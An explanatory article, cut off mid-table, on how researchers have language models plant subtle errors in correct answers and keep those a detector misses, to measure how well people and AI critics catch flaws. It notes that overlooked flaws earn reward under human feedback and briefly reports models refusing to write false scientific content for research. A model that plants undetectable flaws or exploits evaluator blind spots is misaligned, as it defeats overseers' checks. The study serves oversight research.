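# Planted errors written by language models and filtered by what a detector misses

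## Planted errors and why easy ones are filtered out

A planted error is a flaw that a researcher deliberately puts into a correct answer, so that its location and nature are known in advance. Researchers plant errors to test how well people and machines check the answers of language models, the AI systems that write text and code. A rater is a person who judges such answers, either to evaluate a model or to give it a training signal. A critic is a language model asked to find the flaws in an answer.

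In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A flaw that they overlook therefore earns the same reward as correct work. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle and human trainers struggle to spot them.

A checker's reports don't show how many mistakes it missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers. People reviewed the 316 mistakes the model reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. There was no list of the mistakes the model missed, so the researchers put 90 mistakes of their own into papers. The model found 60% of them.

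The technique is older than language models. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a scientific paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a survey of how journals vet articles. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing, describes a larger trial with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The trial used three papers with nine major planted errors each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and they found 2.6 to 3 errors on average. The share of planted errors that a rater or critic finds is the detection rate, around 30% in this trial, and the rest is the miss rate.

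### A worked example

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of a critic called CriticGPT, gives an example of a planted error. Someone asks a chatbot for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. The chatbot returns a correct function, and a researcher changes its last line.

```python
# correct answer
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

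# the same answer with a planted error
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The two lines look equivalent. As Batchelder explains for a similar case in *Names and values*, the correct form builds a new inner list on every pass, while multiplication builds one inner list and repeats the reference to it. With three lists, both functions print `[[], [], []]`, so a quick test shows no difference. But if a user then adds "a" to the first inner list, the correct version holds `[['a'], [], []]`, while the altered one holds `[['a'], ['a'], ['a']]` because all three entries are the same object.

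A rater sees the request and the altered function, with the edited line unmarked. The researcher also has a note, written when the error was inserted, that every entry refers to the same list, so a change to one appears in all of them. Scoring means comparing the rater's comments with that note.

| Comment on the altered function | Finds the planted error? |
|---|---|
| "All n entries are the same list, so appending to one changes the rest." | Yes |
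| "`n_lists` is a poor name for a function." | No. A fair complaint, perhaps, but about something else |
| "This crashes when n is zero." | No. The claim is false: both versions return an empty list |
| "There is a bug in this code." | No. Nothing shows that the rater has seen the error |

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for scoring the explanations that language models gave after comparing a correct answer with a flawed one. An explanation passes if it points to the specific content of the planted error. It fails if it only declares the other answer more accurate or names a different error. Any such rule leaves some comments borderline. For example, a rater might recommend a list comprehension "for readability" when that is also the correct repair. On a strict reading this is a miss, because the rater did not notice the error.

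Scoring only the verdict instead would be easier, but it can considerably overstate a checker's ability to find errors. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review circuit designs in Verilog, a hardware language. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) planted a different error in each of seven copies of one data science project and had seven models grade them. The untouched project averaged 95%. The copy with made-up data presented as downloaded data averaged 14%, although one model gave it full marks. The copies with the other six errors, including a wrong headline result and a set of tests that tested nothing, each averaged between 90% and 95%. A mark in that range doesn't show whether a grader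 missed the error or noticed it and thought it worth only a point or two.

### Why correct answers go into the mix

A rater who writes "these entries may share a reference" under every function that builds a list would catch the planted error in `n_lists`, but would also make the same complaint about the correct version. Reporting a flaw where there is none is a false alarm. This habit is hard to see in a test made up only of flawed answers, because a checker that calls every answer flawed gets every verdict right. Researchers therefore mix in controls, which are unaltered correct answers.

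Mahmud's results show how misleading a detection rate can be without controls. GPT-4.1 accepted slightly fewer of the faulty designs than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% against 3.5%), but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs used as controls, while Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faults, and they differed mainly in how often they rejected correct designs, which ranged from about 2% to 59%.

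The best control is the same answer without the error, because it keeps the subject, length and style fixed. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct program with a faulty one for every task. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of models that judge mathematical reasoning, used 720 solutions and made four copies of each, with a different type of error in each copy, for a total of 3,600 items including the originals.

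Matched versions also help show whether a complaint was about the planted error. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar test, instructs contributors to repair the error and ask the model again; if the model still reports a mistake, that report is a false alarm. With `n_lists`, the complaint about n being zero would recur on the correct version, showing that it wasn't about the planted error.

Controls have to be correct, which can be hard to guarantee. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models. The models missed about 1% of the faulty programs whether they were asked for only a verdict or also for an explanation and a repair. Asking for the explanation and repair raised the false alarm rate on correct programs from 10.6% to 16.0%. Farrag then checked the programs the models had rejected and found that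 dozens of those labelled correct were defective. With the labels corrected, the false alarm rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

Even these lower rates matter in ordinary use, where most answers are correct. If 10 of 100 submissions are faulty, the detector with the bare verdict flags nearly all of the 10, plus about three of the 90 correct programs. With the richer request, it flags about five of the 90.

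Controls also keep raters from assuming that every item is flawed. A rater who knows that something must be wrong will keep searching until they find something. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives an extreme case. GPT-4o reported one language error in a passage when asked neutrally, but exactly six when told to expect six. The other five were trivial or not errors at all.

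### The ceiling problem

A test with sound controls and careful scoring can still be useless if its planted errors are too easy. Suppose that every rater finds 95 of 100 planted errors, and the other five are hard. A rater who finds two of the five scores 97%, and one who finds four scores 99%. The second rater finds twice as many of the hard errors, but chance alone would often produce a gap of about two points in a set of 100. If all 100 errors were as hard as those five, the same raters would score around 40% and 80%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The easy errors take time to read and give the researcher almost no information about which rater is better.

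When raters find nearly every planted error, the test cannot separate good raters from better ones. This is the ceiling problem. Li and colleagues ran into it when they asked seven models to pick the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. On the full set of 2,092 items, most of the models scored above 90% under most of the conditions tested. The researchers then selected the 245 items that at least one model had got wrong. On the items in this subset with a fabricated fact, scores ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that spread is an artefact of selecting items by the models' own mistakes, but scores on the full set had shown hardly any spread.

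Crudely planted errors are easy to catch, so detectors quickly approach a perfect score. Mahmud compared mechanical edits, such as swapping one operator, with faults that language models had made on their own while writing the same 42 designs. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural faults but only 9 of 504 mechanical ones. Mahmud tentatively suggests that mechanical edits are easier to catch because they change one visible symbol, whereas a model's own fault sits in code that the model generated to look right.

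### The procedure

One remedy is to have a language model write the errors, then discard those that a checker catches. The order of the steps varies between studies, but the basic method is as follows.

1. **Correct answer.** The researcher collects answers already known to be right, through tests, an answer key or expert review. Li and colleagues took theirs from existing sets of exam and quiz questions. For the running example, it is the version of `n_lists` with the list comprehension.

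2. **Rewrite.** A language model, the rewriter, receives the correct answer with an instruction to make it subtly wrong, and the researcher keeps a record of what changed. All the planted errors produced this way form the candidate pool.

3. **Validity check.** Someone confirms that each rewritten answer really contains an error and that a reader could discover it. An item that fails on either count is invalid. For `n_lists`, appending to one inner list and printing the result settles the matter. Prose is harder: in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a study of errors in financial documents, GPT-4o screened the generated errors and then five experts went through what was left.

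4. **Detector run.** A reference detector reviews every candidate. It may be one critic, or a panel of critics or raters, and it may review each item several times. The researcher compares its comments with the recorded error, just as with a rater.

5. **Keep or discard.** A keep rule fixed in advance, such as "missed in all three runs", decides which items stay. If the detector points out that the inner lists are one object, `n_lists` goes; if it grumbles about the name and moves on, `n_lists` stays. The survivors are the kept set, and their share of the candidate pool is the yield. Li and colleagues' rule, at least one wrong choice among seven models, had a yield of 11.7%.

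6. **Measurement.** The raters or critics under study review the kept errors, mixed with correct controls, and the researcher works out their detection and false alarm rates.

Steps 4 and 5 are adversarial filtering, which means building a dataset by discarding the items that a chosen model handles correctly. They also create the central problem, because the kept set is a selected sample of the rewriter's errors, and how hard it is depends partly on the detector used to select it. If the detector tends to overlook shared references, the kept set will be full of cases like `n_lists`, and a rater who happens to know that trap will look excellent on it.

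## Prompting a model to make a correct answer subtly wrong

In the CriticGPT study, people planted the errors. McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to plant them as a natural next step, and thought its errors might be closer to an assistant's usual mistakes. Other researchers have since used models to plant errors, mostly by prompting them rather than training them.

### What the rewriter receives and returns

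The rewriter receives the question, the correct answer and an instruction about what to break. It returns the changed text, the text it replaced and an explanation of the error. For `n_lists`, the input and output might look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Write a Python function that makes a list of n lists |
| Correct answer | The function with the list comprehension |
| Instruction | Introduce one error in how the code copies or shares data |
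| Original text (returned) | `return [[] for _ in range(n)]` |
| Changed text (returned) | `return [[]] * n` |
| Explanation (returned) | All n entries are the same list, so a change to one appears in all of them |

The researcher scores a rater's comments against the explanation, and a program uses the original text to find where to make the change. In *FLAWS*, a test built from papers accepted at a machine learning conference, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had the rewriter copy out the passage to be altered and supply a replacement. A program then searched the paper for that passage. Because rewriters sometimes misquote, the program also accepted near matches that were more than 90% similar. That rule removed 402 of the 3,373 errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro that had reached this step, and 364 of 1,722 by GPT-5.

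Other output formats have their own problems. *Tricky²* (2026), which adds model-written bugs to programs that already contain human ones, asks the model for the character positions of the new code. Xi and colleagues avoided position numbers because language models often get them wrong. A rewriter can also return the whole answer, but in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026), Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues found that models often returned the program unchanged. They got better results by asking for a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add.

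Most prompts ask for exactly one error. If the rewriter adds a second, a rater who finds only that one counts as having missed the planted error. One error can still require several edits, because an altered assumption has to be changed everywhere it appears. It can also undermine unedited passages. *FLAWS* therefore has a fresh copy of the model list every passage that the error affects, and gives credit to a reviewer who points to any of them.

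The *FLAWS* prompt also rules out typos, formatting slips and sentences that flatly contradict the sentences around them. The altered paper should remain coherent, and the error should resemble a mistake that the paper's authors could have made. Readers must also be able to identify the error from the text alone. If a rewriter changes a measurement from 4.1 to 4.3 and nothing else in the paper depends on the figure, even an expert could not find the error.

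The correct and flawed answers should be similar in length, because some models treat length as a sign of quality. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the flawed answers to about twice their length while leaving the error in place. When asked to pick the better of two answers, GPT-4o chose the correct one about nine times in ten without the padding. It chose correctly both with and without the padding on only 62% of items, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

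Models that plant errors don't reliably follow the rules in their prompts. *BugGen 2.0* (2026), a system that plants bugs in hardware designs, was a response to an earlier workflow in which the constraints were only advice, so the model could violate them or repeat a failed edit. In the new version, ordinary code chooses where to edit and validates the result, and the model only rewrites the selected lines.

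### Fixed error types or broken claims

Li and colleagues built their test set, JudgerEva-Standard, around four fixed types of error, with a separate prompt for each. Each type accounts for 523 of the 2,092 items. The table shows each type of error applied to this invented answer: "ACE inhibitors usually lower blood pressure, because they reduce a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Pregnant women should not take them."

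| Type | What the rewriter does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Adds one plausible but unsupported claim | "Chemists first isolated them from willow bark." |
| Logical reversal | Flips one relationship, such as cause and effect | "They reduce a hormone that narrows blood vessels, because they usually lower blood pressure." |
| Overclaim | Turns a qualified statement into an absolute one | "ACE inhibitors always lower blood pressure." |
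| Omission | Deletes one essential condition | The sentence about pregnancy disappears |

The choice of error types affects which model looks best. Of the seven models Li and colleagues tested as judges, GPT-4o-mini came last on fabrications (67%), reversals (88%) and overclaims (94%), but tied for first on omissions (95%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on fabrications (97%) and last on omissions (86%), a weakness that a test without omissions would have missed.

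Xi and colleagues saw two drawbacks in fixed error types. Any list covers only some possible mistakes, and a type chosen in advance may have little to do with a given paper's argument. They therefore used one prompt to have a model list the paper's major claims, each of which must be falsifiable, and a second to get an error that undermines one of those claims. From the same 623 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025 errors this way and GPT-5 produced 9,154.

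One of the papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. It claims that a ring of them could be assigned up to 30% of its members' papers without being detected. Assignments depend on a score S for each reviewer and paper. The score combines T, the similarity between the paper and the reviewer's own writing, with b, which is 1 if the reviewer bid on the paper and 0 otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula for S.

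```
original:  S = 0.5 × T × 2^b
changed:   S = 0.5 × T + 0.1 × b
```

In one of the paper's datasets, the average text similarity T is 0.52. A reviewer with that similarity scores 0.26 without a bid. Bidding raises the score to 0.52 under the original formula, but only to 0.36 under the changed one. According to the rewriter's explanation, a bonus that small would often fail to outweigh text similarity, so the method no longer supports the claim about 30% of papers.

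The changed formula looks reasonable, and nothing nearby contradicts it. To catch the error, a reader has to work out how the formula would affect the assignments and then doubt the reported results. When asked to find errors in the altered paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the error it had written. Grok 4 quoted the formula as the sixth of seven suspect passages, which counted as finding the error.

Breaking a claim ensures that the error matters to the argument, whereas a stray false detail may not matter. However, it gives researchers less control over how many errors of each type they get. They would have to sort the errors by type before reporting that a judge misses omissions, which they could report directly if they had planted fixed types in equal numbers.

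Models tend to repeat the same kinds of error when the choice is left entirely to them. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to put bugs into existing software projects. Most of the bugs were either faulty record-keeping of a program's state or mistakes about whether data is copied or shared. The error in `n_lists` is of the second kind.

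### Refusals and superficial errors

Xi and colleagues found that models with stricter safety rules occasionally refused to write false scientific content, even though the prompt begins by explaining that the errors are for research. The researchers discarded those attempts and still obtained at least one error for every paper. Refusals would do more harm if they clustered in one subject. A rewriter that refused to falsify drug doses, for example, would leave a medical test with too few of the errors that matter most.

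A more common problem is that the errors are superficial. In early trials for *FLAWS*, models sometimes made only stylistic mistakes, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand a core conceptual flaw. Szalontai and colleagues saw the same problem in code, mainly with small open models, which often introduced simple, easily noticed bugs. They also examined DebugBench, an earlier collection of bugs written by GPT-4. Of its 1,414 faulty Python programs, 832 don't parse, so Python reports a syntax error before a reviewer reads the code.

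Szalontai and colleagues trained an open model to insert bugs instead of prompting one. They searched a large archive of solutions to programming problems and collected 10,310 pairs in which the same person had submitted a rejected program and a similar accepted one. They used these pairs to train the model to produce the diff that turns the accepted program into the rejected one. The trained model then generated 12,629 faulty versions of new programs that parse but fail at least one test. Thirteen open models were consistently worse at repairing these bugs than those in older collections.

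### Traces of editing

A reviewer can sometimes recognise an edited answer without understanding the error. Extreme cases in DebugBench include a comment that reads "Here is the bug" and a variable called `unclosedString`. Less obvious traces include altered spacing and comments that no longer fit the code. A reviewer who reacts to such traces gets credit for finding errors but would do worse on real mistakes that lack these traces. *Tricky²* prompts the rewriter to avoid comments and formatting changes.

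Length can also reveal a planted error. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) studied real pairs of faulty and repaired Java code. Repairs usually add something, such as a check for a missing value, so a rule that calls the shorter version faulty was right 84.7% of the time. Two small models trained to tell the versions apart were right 70.4% and 74.8% of the time, and fell to about chance on the 36 pairs in which the repair didn't make the code longer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94% on those pairs, so they didn't depend on length. A rewriter that plants errors by deleting checks or conditions will create the same cue.

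McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, to see whether the edits left traces. Each classifier was a language model trained on examples of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a new piece was good. The test gave equal weight to edited and unedited code, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was low for small models and rose smoothly with model size.

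The small models' poor results are reassuring, because if the edits had left an obvious mark, a small model could have learned to detect it without understanding the code. Good results from a large model are harder to interpret, because it may have detected either a trace of the edit or the bug itself. The check also covers only the contractors' edits. A language model has its own writing patterns, so each new rewriter needs a new classifier.

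A classifier's score does not show how hard an error is to find. In the 10% of cases where McAleese and colleagues' largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### Resemblance to natural errors

A planted error can show no trace of having been planted and still differ from the mistakes that models make by accident. McAleese and colleagues compared bugs planted by their contractors with bugs that raters had noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch, partly because raters had already caught every one of the ChatGPT bugs. From training on planted bugs, one version of CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

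To get more natural bugs, Sonwane and colleagues also asked their agent to add a new feature to a project and kept the result if it broke an existing test. These accidental bugs had a mix of types much like that of human bugs, while the deliberate ones clustered in the two families described above. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 41.4% of the accidental ones. GPT-4o did better on the accidental bugs, repairing 18.5% of them and 13.4% of the deliberate ones.

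The deliberate bugs are less natural in kind than the accidental ones, but closer to real bugs in size. They came with changes to 1.3 files and a net 12 lines on average, compared with 4.2 files and a net 416 lines for the accidental ones. The averages for SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs, are 1.2 files and 6 lines.

Planted bugs can also look realistic individually. In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent planted bugs in machine learning projects without a fixed list of types. A language model rated nearly half of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for realism, and a human expert found 27 of a random 30 plausible. All the models tested had the most trouble repairing the bugs rated most realistic. These were typically poorly chosen settings that hurt results on a particular dataset but don't look wrong in the code.

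Real examples in the prompt help somewhat. Eslamloo and Roy gave a rewriter real pairs of faulty and repaired code and a target size. For one common type of Java bug, the output matched the structure of real code better than output produced without this guidance. But the rewriter compressed examples longer than about 20 statements and reproduced less of the incidental code around the bug. A reviewer may find the bug more easily than in a real program because there is less code to read.

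Most of this evidence is about repairing errors, which is a different task from noticing them. Mahmud did study detection and found that reviewers miss natural faults more often than planted ones, but the planted faults were mechanical edits, not errors written by a rewriter.

### The subtlety gate

Li and colleagues tried to control difficulty by having GPT-4o, in a separate call, score how subtle each error was from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that finding the error required expertise in the subject. If the score was below 4, the rewriter tried again, up to three times. After that, 431 items (20.6%) still scored below 4. One of the researchers confirmed by hand that these contained the intended error, and the team kept them in the set with a flag. The average score was 3.82.

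The subtlety scores predict very little about how hard the errors are for judges. Judges did slightly worse on errors with higher scores, as expected, but the Spearman correlation between subtlety and judge performance was only -0.115. This measure compares two rankings and runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With about 2,000 items, a correlation this weak is still unlikely to be chance, but one ranking accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation).

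Two features of the set probably weaken the correlation. The gate pushed most scores up to 4 or more, which left little variation to compare, and the judges got most items right whatever the score. Omissions provide a more direct test, because 254 of the 523 failed the gate. Removing those 254 changed each judge's score on omissions by at most 1.7 points, so the failed and passed omissions differed in difficulty by at most about 3.5 points for any judge.

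### A second rewriter

Li and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 items, 50 of each type, to replace GPT-4o's. The questions, correct answers, prompts and subtlety gate stayed the same. The new errors' average subtlety rating from the gate was 3.88, nearly the same as the 3.82 for the full original set.

All seven judges did worse on all five measures, by an average of 17.8 points. The largest drop was 40 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on fabricated facts. The last column of the table gives the Spearman correlation between the judges' rankings on the two sets of errors.

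| Measure | Average change in points | Smallest and largest drop | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | -32.6 | 22 and 40 | 1.00 |
| Logical reversal | -13.1 | 3 and 24 | 0.91 |
| Overclaim | -11.6 | 5 and 26 | 0.84 |
| Omission | -8.9 | 4.9 and 16 | 0.25 |
| Correct with the answers in either order | -22.7 | 12.5 and 34.2 | 0.93 |

The judges' rankings mostly held. On fabrications, the seven judges finished in the same order with either rewriter. The order changed only on omissions, but the judges' scores on the new errors were within 10 points of one another, and with only 50 items, differences that small are mostly noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge overall, was again last on omissions.

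Models showed no clear advantage or disadvantage when judging errors they had written. GPT-4o wrote the full set and ranked sixth of the seven judges on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22 points on fabrications when it had written the errors, the smallest loss of any judge.

The experiment doesn't establish why the scores fell. Claude may have written subtler errors, or more answers with no real error in them. Some judges may also have preferred Claude's prose. In the original set, GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers and expanded many of the correct ones, so the two read alike. In the new set, Claude's flawed answers were compared with those same correct answers.

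Whatever the cause, two sets of errors with the same subtlety rating produced very different scores. Li and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only between errors from the same rewriter. Subtlety ratings also don't establish whether a detector will miss an error, so a researcher has to run the detector to find out.

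## Deciding which errors the detector has missed

Researchers were filtering test items with detectors before language models could write convincing errors. The method comes from multiple-choice tests of common sense, in which a model could often identify the wrong answers by their style. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a filter to remove these clues and named it adversarial filtering.

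### Filters that train their own detector

A SWAG question describes a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and offers four endings. The right one is usually the video caption that came next. A language model wrote 1,023 candidates for the wrong endings to each scene, and the filter narrowed these to nine.

1. Assign nine of the wrong endings to each scene.
2. Split the scenes at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
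3. Train a classifier on the training scenes to score how likely an ending is to be the real one.
4. In each test scene, pick out the easy wrong endings, which are those that score below the real ending.
5. Replace two of the easy endings with unused ones that score higher.
6. Make a new split and repeat until the process settles.

Suppose the classifier gives the real ending a score of 0.6 and three of the wrong endings scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The endings at 0.1 and 0.3 are easy, because the classifier correctly ranks them below the real one. An unused ending with a score of 0.65 could replace either of them.

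The classifier combined four small models that used only features of style, such as length, how predictable the wording was and which common words appeared. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. To save time, Zellers and colleagues ran the first 100 rounds with only one of the four models. The four together could still detect the endings that this model missed, and their accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three were added to the filter. People could still answer the finished questions. A majority vote of five workers was right 88% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the best model.

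*HellaSwag* (2019) reused the procedure with a stronger detector, the language model BERT-Large. Training sometimes failed and left BERT at about 25% accuracy, which is chance with four options. *HellaSwag* made no replacements in those rounds. A detector that is guessing misses easy and hard endings alike, so its misses don't identify the hard ones.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a lighter method called AFLite, which removes items from an existing dataset and so doesn't need a large supply of written replacements. They applied it to datasets including SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

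In each round, AFLite splits the data at random 64 times. For each split, it trains a simple classifier on 50,000 pairs and uses it to label the rest. Each pair gets a predictability score based only on the classifiers that did not train on it.

```
predictability score = correct predictions / all predictions
```

AFLite scores each pair by the fraction of classifiers that label it correctly, so if 40 of 50 classifiers are right, the score is 0.80. Each round, it removes up to 10,000 pairs that score at least 0.75, starting with the highest scores. It stops when fewer than 10,000 pairs reach that threshold. A pair that 35 of 50 classifiers label correctly scores 0.70 and stays, at least for that round.

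About 92,000 training pairs remained after filtering. RoBERTa, a strong model at the time, scored 92.6% on the full dataset but 62.6% on the filtered one. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter probably removed some pairs that were easy for legitimate reasons. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of pairs in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%, so the repeated rounds made a difference.

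### What changes with planted errors

In SWAG, the caption that actually came next was not always the best ending. Workers who checked the questions ranked it first or second only 73.7% of the time, and Zellers and colleagues dropped or reworked the other questions. The label for a planted error comes from the edit, so it is correct as long as the edit introduced an error.

The detector is usually a general language model with a prompt, not a classifier trained on the candidate pool, so it checks each candidate separately. Adding 1,000 other errors to the pool would not affect whether it finds the shared reference in `n_lists`. In AFLite, by contrast, removing some items changes the training data for the next round, which changes the scores of the remaining items.

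A prompted detector also protects less against traces of editing than a trained classifier does. If flawed answers in the pool tend to be shorter than correct ones, a classifier trained on the pool can learn this, and the filter will discard the items it can identify by length. A prompted detector never sees the labels, so it can't learn the pattern. The kept set may still contain the cue, and a model trained on similar data could later exploit it.

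Repeated runs can replace AFLite's random splits. A prompted detector's answers often vary from run to run, so the share of runs in which it finds an error serves as a predictability score. With four runs, a threshold of 0.75 would discard any error the detector found three or four times.

A prompted detector returns text, so the researcher has to decide what that text must contain to count as finding the error. A classifier doesn't require this decision because its label is either right or wrong.

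### Verdicts, choices and locations

Under the loosest definition, a detector misses an error when it calls the flawed answer correct. But it can reject a flawed answer without identifying the error. On Mahmud's circuit designs, a filter based on Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts would keep 26% of the faults, while one that kept every fault the model failed to identify would keep 59%.

A miss can also be a wrong choice between two answers, as in the test by Li and colleagues. A detector that can't tell the two answers apart will still choose correctly about half the time, so the filter will discard about half of the errors the detector can't recognize. Showing each pair in both orders helps, because a detector that always picks the first answer will be right in one order and wrong in the other, and the researcher can count that as a miss.

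A detector may choose correctly in both orders for a bad reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly on 89.7% of Li and colleagues' 245 hard items, but they estimate that it both chose correctly and gave an explanation that supported the choice on only 76.9%. Requiring such an explanation would raise its misses from about 10% of the items to about 23%.

Other tests require the detector to locate the error. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, gave language models pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant, with a flaw planted in one turn of one conversation. To get credit, a model had to identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and which of seven types of flaw it was. With five turns per conversation, a random guess would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting all three right, compared with 1 in 2 for the conversation alone.

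A definition this strict also causes a problem when a detector notices a flaw but misnames it. The weakest models in the study overused the label "evasion", which means that the assistant avoided the question. For the weakest model, the share of flaws with that label was 41.6 percentage points too high. If such a model were the reference detector, the kept set would include flaws that it had found in the right place but put in the wrong category.

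Tang and colleagues also scored the models without requiring them to identify the type of flaw. The gaps between models narrowed, but their ranking hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.968). This is reassuring for ranking detectors, but a filter depends on which individual items count as misses, and those can change even when the ranking is stable.

### How closely a quotation must match

In *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues had the detector quote the passages it flagged as wrong. A program compared each quotation with the passages that the planted error affected, counting how many words would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other.

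```
similarity = 1 - (word edits / words in the longer text)
```

The error counted as found if any quotation had a similarity above 0.5. For texts of several sentences, the program also compared shorter runs of sentences and used the highest score.

The table shows how the rule would work on the overclaim from the blood pressure example, "ACE inhibitors always lower blood pressure." The last quotation comes from a correct sentence, invented for this example, elsewhere in the same answer.

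| Quotation from the detector | Edits | Similarity | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ACE inhibitors always lower blood pressure" | 0 | 1.00 | Found | Found | Found |
| "inhibitors always lower pressure" | 2 | 0.67 | Found | Found | Missed |
| "always lower" | 4 | 0.33 | Found | Missed | Missed |
| "ACE inhibitors can raise blood potassium" | 3 | 0.50 | Found | Missed | Missed |

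No threshold classifies all four cases correctly, because the quotation "always lower" contains exactly the faulty words but scores lower than a correct sentence that happens to share three words with the flawed one. If the threshold is high, real finds are counted as misses and easy errors enter the kept set. A low threshold counts quotations of the wrong passage as finds, which removes errors that the detector never noticed.

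Xi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 by comparing results with human judgment on a small set of examples. Some real cases are close to that threshold. In the paper about colluding reviewers, Grok 4's quotation of the altered formula had a similarity of 0.62, so the error would have counted as missed at a threshold of 0.7.

The list of affected passages also changes which errors count as missed. For the altered formula, the list included five statements of the paper's results, such as the claim that colluders could get up to 30% of the papers they wanted. A detector that quoted one of those statements for an unrelated reason would have received credit for finding the error.

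To test the matching rule, Xi and colleagues checked 190 reviews of flawed papers by hand and judged that 42 had identified the planted error. They compared these judgments with the word measure, a language model's classification of whether the passages matched, and a rule that accepted a match from either. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Matching rule | Finds scored as misses (of 42) | Misses scored as finds (of 148) |
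|---|---|---|
| Word similarity above 0.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Language model's opinion | 16 | 15 |
| Either of the two | 4 | 18 |

The *FLAWS* filter used word similarity alone, while the later measurement accepted a match from either method. An error could therefore pass the filter because it missed a match with a correct quotation, and then count as found when another model quoted the same passage. If the filter made this mistake as often as in the hand-checked reviews, it would have scored about one in five real finds as a miss.

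### How many runs must miss

Suppose a detector runs three times, and each run independently finds a particular error with probability p. A rule that keeps errors missed at least once keeps this one with probability 1 − p³, since p³ is the chance that all three runs find it. Requiring at least two misses gives a probability of 3p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)³, and requiring three gives (1 − p)³.

| Chance of finding the error per run | Kept if missed in a single run | Kept if missed at least once in three | Kept if missed at least twice in three | Kept if missed all three times |
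|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

If the detector runs three times and finds each error 80% of the time, the most lenient rule, which requires at least one miss, keeps 49% of the errors. The strictest, which requires three misses, keeps 0.8%. The CriticGPT study used the lenient rule.

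Whether extra runs make a filter stricter depends on the rule. Under "missed at least once", each run gives the detector another chance to miss an error, so three runs keep more easy errors than one. With ten runs, the rule would keep 89% of errors that the detector finds 80% of the time. Under "missed every time", more runs remove more errors, including hard ones. Three runs already discard almost half of the errors that the detector finds only 20% of the time.

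The strict rule also needs a much larger pool of candidate errors. The researcher can stop testing an error as soon as the detector finds it, so an error with an 80% detection rate takes 1.24 runs on average. But only one such error in 125 survives, so the researcher needs 155 runs for each one kept. Under the lenient rule, the researcher can stop at the first miss. An error with the same detection rate takes 2.44 runs on average, but nearly half of these errors survive, so the researcher needs about five runs for each one kept.

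None of this applies if every run gives the same answer. Where the model allowed it, Li and colleagues used a setting that makes a model answer nearly the same way every time. With that setting, p is close to 0 or 1, so three runs provide little more information than one run does.

### Panels of detectors

A panel uses several different detectors instead of running one repeatedly, but the researcher still has to decide how many of them must miss an error for it to count as missed. Suppose three detectors find 90%, 70% and 50% of the errors in a pool. The number of errors that count as missed depends on the researcher's rule and on how much the detectors' misses overlap. The table compares unrelated misses with nested ones, where the weaker detectors miss everything that a stronger one misses.

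| Keep rule | Yield if misses are unrelated | Yield if misses are nested |
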